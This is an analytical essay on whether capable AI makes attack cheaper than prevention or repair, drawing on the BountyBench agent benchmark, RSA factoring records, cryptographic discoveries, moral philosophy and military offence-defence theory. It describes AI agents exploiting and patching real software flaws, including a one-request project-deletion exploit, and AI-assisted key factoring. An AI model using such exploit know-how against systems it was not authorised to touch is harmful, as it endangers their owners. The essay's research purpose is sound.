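# Is Destruction Cheaper than Repair for Capable AI Systems?

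## The claim, its four premises and the costs it compares

The offence-defence balance in artificial intelligence (AI) is how easy it is to use AI systems to attack compared with using them to defend. The balance is in question because most of the relevant abilities can serve either purpose. A system that is good at analysing program code can find a flaw for the company that wrote the code or for a criminal, and a system with expertise in virology can help someone design a vaccine or spread a disease. Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI assume that a system able to do damage will arrive before one able to prevent or undo it.

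In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that without countermeasures AI will keep lowering the barrier to destruction on a larger and larger scale. He thinks that defence might keep up with attack in computer security, but that it is much less likely to in biology. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), an essay on AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task, argues that simple offensive technologies can be very hard to defend against and that nothing in nature requires defence to match offence. Nielsen grants that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and doubts only that institutions can do so if AI improves very fast.

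In this argument, destruction means causing a loss of function, life, data or trust, intentionally or recklessly. Prevention is work done before an attack to make it fail or do less harm, and repair is work done after the damage to restore what the victim lost. Defence covers both, as well as detecting and responding to attacks.

### The argument

Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Damage needs fewer things to go right than making or mending does.
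2. So causing a harm costs less than preventing or undoing it.
3. So AI systems become able to do harmful tasks at a lower level of ability than the matching protective tasks.
4. Protective abilities, once they exist, reach use more slowly than harmful ones.

The conclusion is that more capable AI brings more harm than repair.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) made nearly all of this argument for computer security in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. A defender has to guard every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. An attacker loses little when an attack fails and can try again, but a faulty automatic fix can break the product, so automating fixes takes more ability than automating attacks, and people also have to check the results. Fixes are then slow to reach users. Hospital systems took 471 days on average to deploy them. Guo and colleagues concluded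 that AI would help attackers more in the short term. They thought it could later help defenders more, once defenders used it to search their own software systematically and to prove parts of it secure.

Both steps that begin with "so" can fail. A task with few requirements still takes a lot of effort if one of them is hard to meet. Nielsen mentions people who drew up plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons; as far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. The effort a task takes also doesn't determine how early AI systems learn to do it. Guo and colleagues themselves list protective techniques that attackers can use unchanged, such as searching code for flaws. Attackers and defenders need the same ability for these techniques, however much effort each side spends.

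The premise about slow uptake concerns organisations more than AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, points out that many organisations struggle with even basic security practices, so better defensive tools may go unused. Some newer evidence is more encouraging for defenders. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large US technology firms with early access to a flaw-finding model more than doubled their disclosures of flaws, relative to firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But a published fix still has to reach customers' machines, and the hospital figure concerns that last step.

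Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion holds only if someone carries out the harm. Amodei says the best objection to worries about biological attack is that people may not attempt what AI makes possible, because the work takes months and could infect the attacker. He answers that a rare motive has to arise only once. This answer is strong where a single attack could kill millions, but much weaker where each attack does limited damage.

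### A deleted project

Software is a small example in which all the costs are visible. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, and an exploit is a working use of that flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only those who install it.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems, built from 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real software systems. Each vulnerability had earned someone a bug bounty, the reward an organisation pays to outsiders who report flaws. The benchmark tests AI agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as AI that plans towards a goal, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The agents had to find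 a vulnerability, or exploit or patch one that the researchers described to them.

One of the systems was Lunary, a web platform for people who build AI products. Its code did not check that a project belonged to a user's organisation before letting them delete it, so one customer could delete another's projects. Exploiting the flaw took a single request after an ordinary login. One AI agent fixed it by adding one condition to one line of code. Zhang and colleagues accepted a patch only if the exploit failed and the rest of the product, including login, registration and the normal handling of projects, still worked.

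Both sides had more work to do than that suggests. The attacker also needed the target project's identifier, which an outsider could not get without exploiting another flaw; in the exploit task, the researchers supplied it. On the repair side, someone had to notice that the condition was missing before anyone could add it. Across the benchmark, the reward for fixing a flaw averaged about a quarter of the reward for reporting it. This ratio is only a rough guide to the relative effort, since one of the bounty programmes splits its payments 80 to 20 by rule.

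The patch doesn't recover a project that a customer has already lost. Restoring the data is trivial if there is a backup, but without one the customer can only redo the work.

### Four comparisons

People who say that attack is cheaper than defence may be making any of four comparisons, which lead to different conclusions in the Lunary case.

| Comparison | What it sets side by side | The deleted project |
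|---|---|---|
| Attack against prevention | The attacker's cost and the cost of stopping the attack beforehand | One request; one added condition, plus the search for the flaw |
| Attack against repair | The attacker's cost and the cost of restoring what the victim lost | One request; trivial with a backup, impossible without |
| Outlay against loss | What the attacker spends and what the victim loses | One request; anything from a trial project to months of work |
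| Skill against skill | What each side must know how to do | Sending a request, once someone has found the flaw; editing a line of code |

The useful number for prevention and repair is the cost ratio, which is what the defender must spend to prevent or undo a harm divided by what the attacker spends to cause it. A ratio above one favours the attacker. This is close to the older military idea of an offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes as the comparative investment each side needs to win.

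The ratio for prevention varies widely from task to task. It is small for the single line in Lunary. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a case where it is large, in which a language model writes a plausible but false security report in seconds and an expert spends hours or days finding out that it is worthless. The paper also cites research on attackers who hide new vulnerabilities inside supposed fixes, where attacking costs about a thousandth of what defending costs.

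The comparison also depends heavily on which costs one counts. Lunary's operator can change the code once and protect every customer it hosts, so the cost per customer is tiny. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is higher if the defender must find every comparable flaw in the product while the attacker needs only one. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a figure produced by one shouldn't be used to answer a question about the other.

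The cost of repair depends largely on what somebody did before the attack. Keeping a backup counts as prevention here because it makes a later attack less harmful, and it also makes repair cheap. Two victims of the same attack can therefore suffer very different losses, depending on how they prepared. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates the initial harm, such as a criminal getting into a company's files, from the impact that follows, such as deaths or economic damage. Society can make the harmful use harder to attempt, make it less likely to succeed, or soften the impact afterwards. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the paper's examples of softening the impact are compensation schemes, spare capacity and rapid repair plans.

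A large loss from a cheap attack does not by itself prove that defence is expensive. Suppose an attack costs $10, does $1 million of damage, and would have failed against a $5 precaution. The loss is 100,000 times what the attacker spent, but the precaution costs half as much as the attack, so the cost ratio for prevention is one half. The loss shows how much the precaution was worth. Large losses from cheap attacks may even be a sign of neglected cheap defences, as one would expect if many organisations fail at basic security. Loss and repair costs also overlap. A company that restores its data from a backup loses roughly the cost of the restoration plus the cost of the interruption, so adding the full value of the data would count the same damage twice.

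Skill is separate from money, and AI affects it most directly. Amodei's worry about biology is mainly about skill. A person able to release a plague today is probably highly trained, with a career and a lot to lose, but AI could give the same skill to someone who has the motive and lacks the training. Cheaper materials would not have that effect. AI can also give skill to defenders, including firms with no security staff, though Guo and colleagues expect such firms to gain little at first because they lack the staff to test and install fixes.

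### Which ability comes first

The premise that harmful abilities arrive at a lower level of AI ability needs a measure of its own. A capability threshold is the lowest level of general AI ability at which a system succeeds at a given task at a stated rate. The threshold gap compares two matched tasks:

threshold gap = threshold of the defensive task − threshold of the offensive task

A positive gap means that attack comes first. AI developers use "capability threshold" in another sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines it as the level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm. A developer whose model reaches this level is supposed to add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. This definition covers only the ability to cause harm, so it cannot show whether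 attack comes first.

The success rate used to compare the two tasks can determine the sign of the gap. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts at no risk, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A defender who installs an untested patch on a hospital's machines cannot retry without risk. The gap may therefore vanish when both tasks are compared at a 50 percent success rate but reappear at the rates each side actually needs. But defenders can also retry wherever a good test catches bad patches before anyone installs them.

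The comparison depends just as much on what counts as success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended under shared constraints. When defenders also had to keep their services running to succeed, their success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers got in. The paper describes this as near-parity. A non-significant difference does not establish near-parity, because a modest advantage for either side could have gone undetected, but the result does count against a large and general lead for attackers.

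The Lunary case shows another way the gap can close. An attacker starting from nothing has to find the flaw before exploiting it, just as a defender has to find it before patching it. If finding the flaw is the hardest part for both, the two tasks have the same threshold and the gap is zero, however easy the exploit is. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 were far worse at finding flaws than at exploiting or patching them. But Guo and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders searching the same software may find different flaws, so an equally able defender can still patch the wrong ones.

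Estimating the danger also requires converting the threshold gap into a length of time. If AI ability rises at a steady pace, the attackers' head start equals the gap divided by that pace, plus the extra time it takes to put protection into use. Faster progress shortens the first part, but it shortens the second only if AI also speeds up installation. At hospitals that need 471 days to deploy a fix, attackers could have more than a year even if the gap is zero.

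The claim assumes that researchers can measure capability separately from the harmful and protective tasks themselves. If people call a system capable because it breaks into networks, the finding that capable systems break into networks is circular. A broad test of reasoning and programming avoids this problem, though no single scale captures every ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how well, in specific conditions. Those conditions can change the result considerably. In BountyBench, the same OpenAI model patched 90 percent of the flaws with one set of tools and 35 percent with another. Safeguards can also hide ability. One BountyBench agent refused to continue about 14 percent of the time, and a refusal is weak evidence of what the system could have done.

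"Systematically" is the harder word to test. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that offensive uses are often easier to develop and deploy, but that the same system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. To test the claim, researchers therefore have to pick matched pairs of tasks from several fields before they see the results, and give both sides comparable tools and effort. The claim holds if the gap is positive in most pairs and stays positive when the success rates and tools change within reasonable limits. If the gap is clearly positive for spreading a disease but close to zero for fixing a web product, the general claim is false and only a narrower claim about biology remains.

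## Why breaking things is thought to be easier than making or mending them

People believed long before AI that destroying things was easier than building them, mostly because of examples such as a match burning down a house that took a year to build. There are also general arguments for this belief: few of the ways to arrange a system's parts produce one that works, a system can fail when a single part does, and some losses can't be reversed. These arguments hold for only some systems.

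### Counting arrangements

Suppose a machine has ten different parts in a row and works only when they are in one particular order. Ten parts can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling them at random will almost always break a working machine and almost never fix a broken one. Physicists use the same reasoning to explain why smoke spreads through a room and doesn't gather again. The smoke has far more spread-out arrangements than concentrated ones.

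The counting argument is sound for random changes, but a repairer who knows the right order doesn't have to search for it. Picking one order out of 3.6 million takes about 22 bits of information, roughly three typed letters. With that information, mending the machine is hardly more work than shuffling it. The argument therefore shows that repair is hard for people who don't know the right order, which is narrower than the claim that breaking things is easier than mending them.

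Many attackers also need the system to be in one of a few specific states. A thief who wants a bank to pay money into the wrong account needs the bank's payment system to keep working. Criminals who lock a company's files for ransom need a reliable way to unlock them, or victims will stop paying. Most broken states are useless to these attackers, so the fact that a system can be broken in more ways than it can work favours an attacker only if nearly any damage will do.

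### Systems that need every part

If a system needs all 100 of its parts, and each part works 99 percent of the time independently of the others, the system works with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. An attacker can stop it by making any one part fail, while the builder has to keep all 100 working. Economists also use this idea to model spending on security.

Spare parts make failure much less likely. With two copies of every part, both copies of a given part fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The whole machine then works with probability 0.9999^100, or 99 percent, so doubling the number of parts cuts the failure rate from 63 percent to 1 percent. The gain is much smaller if the builder makes two complete copies of the original machine and can't swap parts between them, because at least one would work only about 60 percent of the time.

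The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. If one part failure in ten has a cause that disables both copies, such as a power surge, the whole system works only about 90 percent of the time instead of 99, so it fails ten times as often. An attacker can disable both copies deliberately. If they run the same software, one exploit works on both, and if a company keeps its backup on the same network as the original, one intruder can wipe both. The second copy adds no protection against someone who can hit both at once, so the 99 percent figure doesn't predict how often the system will survive such an attack.

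Defenders can make copies less likely to be lost together by making them different or keeping them apart, for instance by storing a backup on a disk that is normally unplugged. An attacker then has to destroy the original and the backup separately.

An attack also has parts that must all work. If it takes ten steps in a row and each works 90 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about 35 percent of the time, and a defender may need to block only one step. The home-made nuclear weapons that Nielsen mentions seem to fail at one step, getting fissile material. Retrying easily can make up for having many steps, so the argument from weak parts is strongest for short attacks that the attacker can repeat safely.

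### Losses that nobody can reverse

Repair needs something to work from, such as a copy, a plan or a surviving population. Nobody can reconstruct the only copy of a manuscript from its ashes, bring a dead person back to life or restore an extinct species. In such cases the cost ratio for repair is infinite, however much the attacker spent. A leaked secret is also beyond repair, even though no information has been lost, because the owner can't make other people forget it.

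This argument is hard to dispute, but it applies only to repair, not to prevention. A fire door costs the same whether the archive behind it holds originals or photocopies. Irreversibility can still make prevention harder indirectly, because a defender who can't repair the damage can't accept even a few successful attacks, and stopping the last few may take far more resources than stopping the first.

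Some benefits are lasting too, so permanence alone doesn't distinguish harm from benefit. Vaccination ended the natural spread of smallpox in the 1970s, and the disease has not come back.

### Is harming easier than benefiting?

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu base a moral argument on the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same degree. In one of their examples, most people with a car could kill several others on any day by driving into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save as many lives. Saving people is possible only when they are already in danger and the rescuer has the means to help, conditions that don't apply to killing them.

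Persson and Savulescu argue that scientific progress therefore increases the harm individuals and small groups can do faster than it increases the good they can do. Even a tiny minority with bad intentions could then cause a catastrophe. They conclude that making people cleverer is dangerous unless people also become morally better, with the help of drugs or genetic changes if those turn out to work.

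Some critics deny that great harm is obviously easier to cause than great benefit. The campaign against smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, shows that a benefit can be enormous, and it has saved people ever since. But it took many thousands of workers and years of effort, so it doesn't show that such benefits are easy to produce. Others reply that the scientific progress Persson and Savulescu fear could also supply the remedy. In answering objections from the philosopher John Harris, Persson and Savulescu maintained that harming is easier and that this is why technological progress causes acute problems. Part of the later debate doesn't address this asymmetry. For example, *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, a reply in *Bioethics*, disputes the assumption that intelligence and morality are separate targets for improvement.

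Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, that wouldn't establish premise 1, because they compare killing a crowd with saving an equally large crowd from some other danger, while premise 1 compares killing the crowd with stopping the driver. A row of steel posts can stop him without anyone waiting for an emergency. Harming can therefore be easier than benefiting in general even when a particular harm is easy to prevent. The posts protect only one street, though, and a driver who doesn't care which crowd he hits can go to another. The example strongly favors the attacker because the targets are interchangeable. It would be much weaker if the driver wanted to kill one particular head of state.

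### A single destructive invention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) depends on only one technology making destruction easy. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than ten years.

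Bostrom describes the default state of the world as one with limited means of preventing crime, limited means of solving global problems, and people with a wide variety of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. In his thought experiment closest to premise 1, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary materials. In reality physics makes nuclear weapons hard to build, but nobody knew that before studying the question. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

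If 1,000 major inventions were drawn from the urn, and each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one black ball would be about 63 percent. But no one knows the true odds, and inventions are not independent. Some defend against others, so the order in which they are drawn also matters. An invention that would be a black ball today might be harmless if it came after a good vaccine or detector.

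David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) argues that complex societies may become so interdependent and so short of spare capacity that ordinary failures bring them down, even without a black ball. This applies the weak-part argument to civilisation, and the remedy is slack and redundancy. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), object to dangerous remedies for catastrophic risk, and the measures Bostrom considers include surveillance of nearly everyone. Their objection doesn't count against Bostrom's hypothesis, which could be true even if the proposed remedies are bad.

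The hypothesis supports a much weaker claim than premise 1. The hypothesis would be true even if one technology made destruction easy and a thousand others made it hard. One such technology might be enough for a catastrophe, but it wouldn't show that damage usually needs fewer things to go right.

### Many copies of the same data

Copying makes some things harder to destroy than to restore. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of deleting any one copy of a file, independently of the rest. With ten copies, the chance of deleting them all is about one in 1,000. Each new copy takes the defender the same small effort and halves the attacker's chance of success. Restoring a deleted copy from any of the others takes almost no effort. Completely destroying a popular book or widely used open-source software would take a huge effort.

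Extra copies protect a file from deletion but make its contents harder to keep secret. The owner must guard every copy of a confidential file and, if a thief publishes it, would have to delete every copy to restore secrecy. Whether damage is easier than repair can therefore depend on which property of an object someone wants to damage.

### Encryption

Encryption is the clearest counterexample to premise 1. If the only way to break a cipher is to try every key, each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's.

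RSA, a widely used encryption method from 1977, has a less extreme version of this advantage. Its security depends on a number that is the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but anyone who wants to break the key has to recover them from the product, which is called factoring. The best known method for ordinary computers takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

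where N is the number to factor. By this formula, going from a 1,024-bit key to a 2,048-bit key multiplies the attacker's work by about 1.2 billion. The defender's computer takes about eight times as long to decrypt a message.

No one can test such a formula directly on the keys in use, since they are meant to be too large to factor. Thome (2024), in *Large-scale computations for PKC*, describes how cryptographers instead extrapolate from factorisations that people have carried out. Most of these involve challenge numbers, which RSA Security began publishing in 1991.

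The public record for factoring an RSA number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored one of 896 bits. Both used AI coding agents. Weis had Anthropic's model Claude adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, and the run took ten days, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

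The 2020 computation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, as Schneier noted in *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). The computing time for the newer records, and the extrapolation to longer keys, come from *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA.

| Length of the number | Status | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | Factored, February 2020 | About 2,700 processor core-years |
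| 862 bits | Factored, September 2026 | About 13.5 GPU-years |
| 896 bits | Factored, September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years |
| 1,024 bits | No public factorisation of the challenge number | About 900 GPU-years (extrapolated) |
| 2,048 bits | No public factorisation | About 1 trillion GPU-years (extrapolated) |

Core-years and GPU-years measure different hardware, so the table can't show exactly how much computation the AI agents saved. The two GPU runs do allow a rough test of the formula, which predicts that the 896-bit number should take about 2.6 times as much work as the 862-bit number. The reported computing time rose about 2.2 times. The agents reduced the computation the known method needs but did not noticeably change how fast that computation grows with key length.

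At market prices, the 862-bit run cost about $400,000. At the same rate, breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost about $27 million, which a government or a large technology company could afford. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost around $30 quadrillion, more than 200 times what the world economy produces in a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the formula ignores practical limits such as memory.

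AI has since improved the methods as well as the software. Kovacs reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found less computationally demanding ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. AI has made short keys obsolete, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Defenders keep their advantage in factoring because, by the formula, they could cancel even a thousandfold increase in speed by adding about 440 bits to a 2,048-bit key.

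#### When the mathematics itself is weak

Longer keys help much less if someone discovers an attack that needs less extra computation as keys get longer. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the defender's advantage depends on the best known attack, and new ideas can reduce that advantage without any new machine. Quantum computers use a much faster factoring method, and estimates of the size needed to break 2,048-bit RSA fell from 20 million qubits, the basic units of such a machine, in 2019 to below a million in 2025, and later to below 100,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, finds the latest figure plausible but has not checked the details.

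In November 2026 Anthropic's AI research produced a result of this kind about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a review group of cryptographers, explains that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and, at the key sizes in use, vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. It therefore threatens nobody's messages today. But the attack means that if users scaled these systems up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed, which weakens the rule that a slightly longer key adds a great deal of protection.

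Less is publicly known about a second discovery. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. But as Johnson points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), neither the companies nor the government have named the affected systems or said whether the flaws only weaken them or break them completely. The defender's advantage in those systems would remain intact after a modest speed-up in attacks but disappear after a complete break, and the public evidence doesn't yet show which the models found.

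Millions of organisations use the same few cryptographic methods, so the discovery of a mathematical weakness in one method can expose everyone who relies on it. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine methods with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had a 5 percent chance of failing over some period, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 percent. CIRG also calls for systems that let users replace a broken method quickly.

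Replacing systems takes the defender a lot of time and work. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. The US government has given its agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). For systems that can't change yet, the National Security Agency (NSA) suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. By the factoring formula, this is about four million times as hard to break as 2,048-bit RSA, but the formula might not apply to an attack that exploits a flaw in the underlying mathematics.

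New encryption can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA warns adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. So encryption can make prevention far easier than attack for years, but if it fails, the victim can't make the messages secret again.

### Where the premise is true

Fewer things have to go right to break a system than to build or repair it when one failure is enough to disable it, or when its spares share a weakness that an attacker can reach. The attacker's task must also be short or safe to repeat, and the attacker must be satisfied with almost any damage, or with any of many similar targets. The comparison with repair also holds if nothing survives to rebuild from.

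An unprotected crowd in an ordinary street has all of these features. A public dataset with independent copies in ten countries has hardly any of them, since an attacker must find and delete every copy while the owner needs only one. Strong encryption protects a secret from the first kind of asymmetry, because an attacker may need an impossible amount of computing to read it. It doesn't protect against the last kind, because the owner can never make the secret private again once someone has read it.

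Defenders choose some of these features, such as where to keep backups. A human life cannot be backed up, so for deaths, the premise that destruction is easier can be false only if preventing a death is at least as easy as causing one.

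## How theorists define the balance between attack and defence

Premise 2 is that causing a harm costs less than preventing or undoing it. Scholars of war have debated a similar claim for decades. According to offence-defence theory, war becomes more likely when conquest is easy, and testing this requires a definition of "easy". Most definitions compare the cost of attacking with the cost of stopping an attack. They leave out the cost of repair, so they apply only to the part of the premise about prevention.

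### From the security dilemma to a ratio of costs

The most important source of the modern theory is a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis about the security dilemma. The dilemma is that when a state arms to protect itself, it often makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that the dilemma is much milder when defence has the advantage, because a state can then protect itself without becoming able to conquer anyone. He defined offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

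Jervis divided the balance between attack and defence into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state does better, with the forces it already has, by striking first or by waiting. The first answer can favour defence while the second favours attack. Suppose two countries park their bombers in the open, and a concrete shelter costs a tenth as much as a bomber. Defence costs less than attack, but until the shelters are built, each country does better by striking first.

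*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) reports that most later writers kept only the question about cost. In 1998, for example, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence. The inverse of this ratio is close to the cost ratio for prevention, in which a number above one favours the attacker. But Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio uses the cost of beating an existing defence, whereas the cost ratio for prevention uses the cost of stopping a given attack. The two are sure to agree only if the ratio of the two budgets alone determines who wins.

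Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, suggests two ways of measuring the balance. One is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources. The other is the resource advantage the aggressor needs for a given chance of success. Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual, even if it's still harder than defence. His view implies that premise 2 is nearly always false for conquest.

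Van Evera, though, counts only taking and holding territory as offence, and an army that can't take a city may still be able to shell it to rubble. Premise 2 is about destruction, which doesn't require the attacker to hold anything afterwards, so the history of conquest is weak evidence for or against the premise.

Van Evera also distinguishes the real balance from leaders' beliefs about it. He tested the theory on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China, and concluded that beliefs about the balance affected the risk of war more than the balance itself did. He found that leaders imagined an offensive advantage more often than they had one. Before 1914, many European governments expected the next war to be short and decisive, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage. Evidently, even experts with every reason to judge the balance correctly can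 misjudge it for weapons that already exist.

### The test for missile defence

Jervis's question about the next dollar became part of US policy in the 1980s. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme on ways to shoot down nuclear missiles. His arms control adviser Paul Nitze set three conditions for deploying such a system. It had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin". According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, the last condition applies to each increment of missile defence, so one more unit of defence has to cost less than the extra attack it stops.

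Nitze announced the conditions in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, shortly before new arms talks with the Soviet Union. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech describes the underlying plan to cut nuclear arms deeply and gradually rely more on non-nuclear defences. That plan would fail if the Soviet Union could overwhelm each new defence cheaply, because it would then have a reason to build more missiles.

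The cost of the next unit can differ greatly from the total cost. Suppose a radar network costs $10 billion, and stopping each missile takes another $10 million of interceptors. Each missile costs the attacker $20 million. Against 100 missiles, the defender spends $11 billion and the attacker $2 billion, a cost ratio of 5.5. Yet the system passes Nitze's test, since each further missile costs the attacker twice what the defender spends to stop it. If both sides kept building, their total spending would be equal at 1,000 missiles, and beyond that the defender would have spent less. Total spending can therefore make defence look hopeless even when the attacker has no reason to build more missiles.

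Nobody could apply the test with much confidence to weapons that did not exist. A Soviet source claimed in 1985 that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the American system, a cost ratio of 50 to 100. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) quoted this as an extreme figure. The foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics of SDI claimed, and that new technology would keep changing the costs. Both sides had a political interest in their estimates.

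The main objection to the test is that it ignores the value of what the defence protects. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, concedes that intercepting a missile probably still costs more than building and deploying one, but argues that if the United States stopped ten North Korean warheads on their way to its cities, no sensible person would object that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads. An aircraft carrier also fails the test, because the newest American type cost about $13 billion and a weapon that could sink it surely costs far less. Costlow adds that the test assumes an adversary who knows the true costs, wants to spend more on beating the defence, and can afford to.

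Costlow is right that a cost ratio above one doesn't make a defence a waste of money. A defence is worth buying if it prevents losses greater than its price, and a rich defender can outspend a poor attacker. At a cost ratio of five, a defender with 20 times the attacker's budget can keep up, but one with only twice the budget can't. Nitze was worried about the second case, because the Soviet Union could afford to go on adding missiles, whereas Costlow's argument is much stronger for North Korea.

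### Skill, organisation and aims

The same weapons can favour attack in one war and defence in another. In 1940 Germany placed nearly all its tanks in ten independent armoured divisions, which could race ahead of the infantry and surround the enemy. France spread more of its tanks among infantry units, so a German attack on France had a much better chance of success than a French attack on Germany. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) uses this case and several others to argue for a broad definition of the balance. Napoleon's armies moved fast in central Europe because they took their food from rich farmland along the way. In Russia, which was poorer, they had to bring long supply columns, and the advantage of attack shrank.

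Bressler and colleagues count everything that helps an attacker or a defender, including geography, nationalism and the fear of massacre, but not the quantity of arms. Other scholars count fewer factors. Keir Lieber, for example, thinks the idea is more useful if it covers only technology. That definition is easier to measure, but it would miss the difference between the French and German armies. Including such differences makes the balance hard to know in advance, because morale and skill often become clear only once the fighting starts. Computer security has the same problem, and Rebecca Slayton, who studied the costs of cyber operations, also stresses skill and organisation.

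This makes it risky to say that a technology "favours attack" without specifying who is using it. It also means AI could shift the balance without any new weapon, by giving one side the skill or coordination it lacked.

The balance also depends on what the attacker wants. An undated essay on the blog The Course Correct describes a hypothetical lowland country that wants half the territory of a mountainous neighbour. Attacking costs it three times what the neighbour pays to defend. Taking all the territory might cost only as much as defending it, because the neighbour has too few people to guard everything. The balance would then shift from 3:1 to 1:1, even though the weapons and the mountains were the same. Strengthening the defence slightly could then even persuade the attacker to try to take all the territory.

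#### When each side both attacks and defends

Rivals usually have to prepare both to attack and to defend, so there are two balances between them, one for each country as the attacker. In the same essay, the mountain country can attack the lowlands for a sixth of what the lowlands must pay to defend themselves. The Course Correct multiplies the two balances, a method it takes from Glaser and Kaufmann. The balance is three when the lowlands attack and one sixth when the mountain country does, which gives one half, and a result below one favours attack. By this measure both countries would rather attack than defend, even though the lowland country pays heavily for its attacks.

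The multiplication assumes that the neighbour spends equally on attack and defence, though the essay doesn't say so. To attack, the lowland country must spend three times what its neighbour spends on defence, and to defend, it must spend six times what its neighbour spends on attack. Defence therefore costs it twice as much as attack only if the neighbour's two budgets are equal. If the neighbour spent half as much on attack as on defence, attack and defence would cost the lowland country the same.

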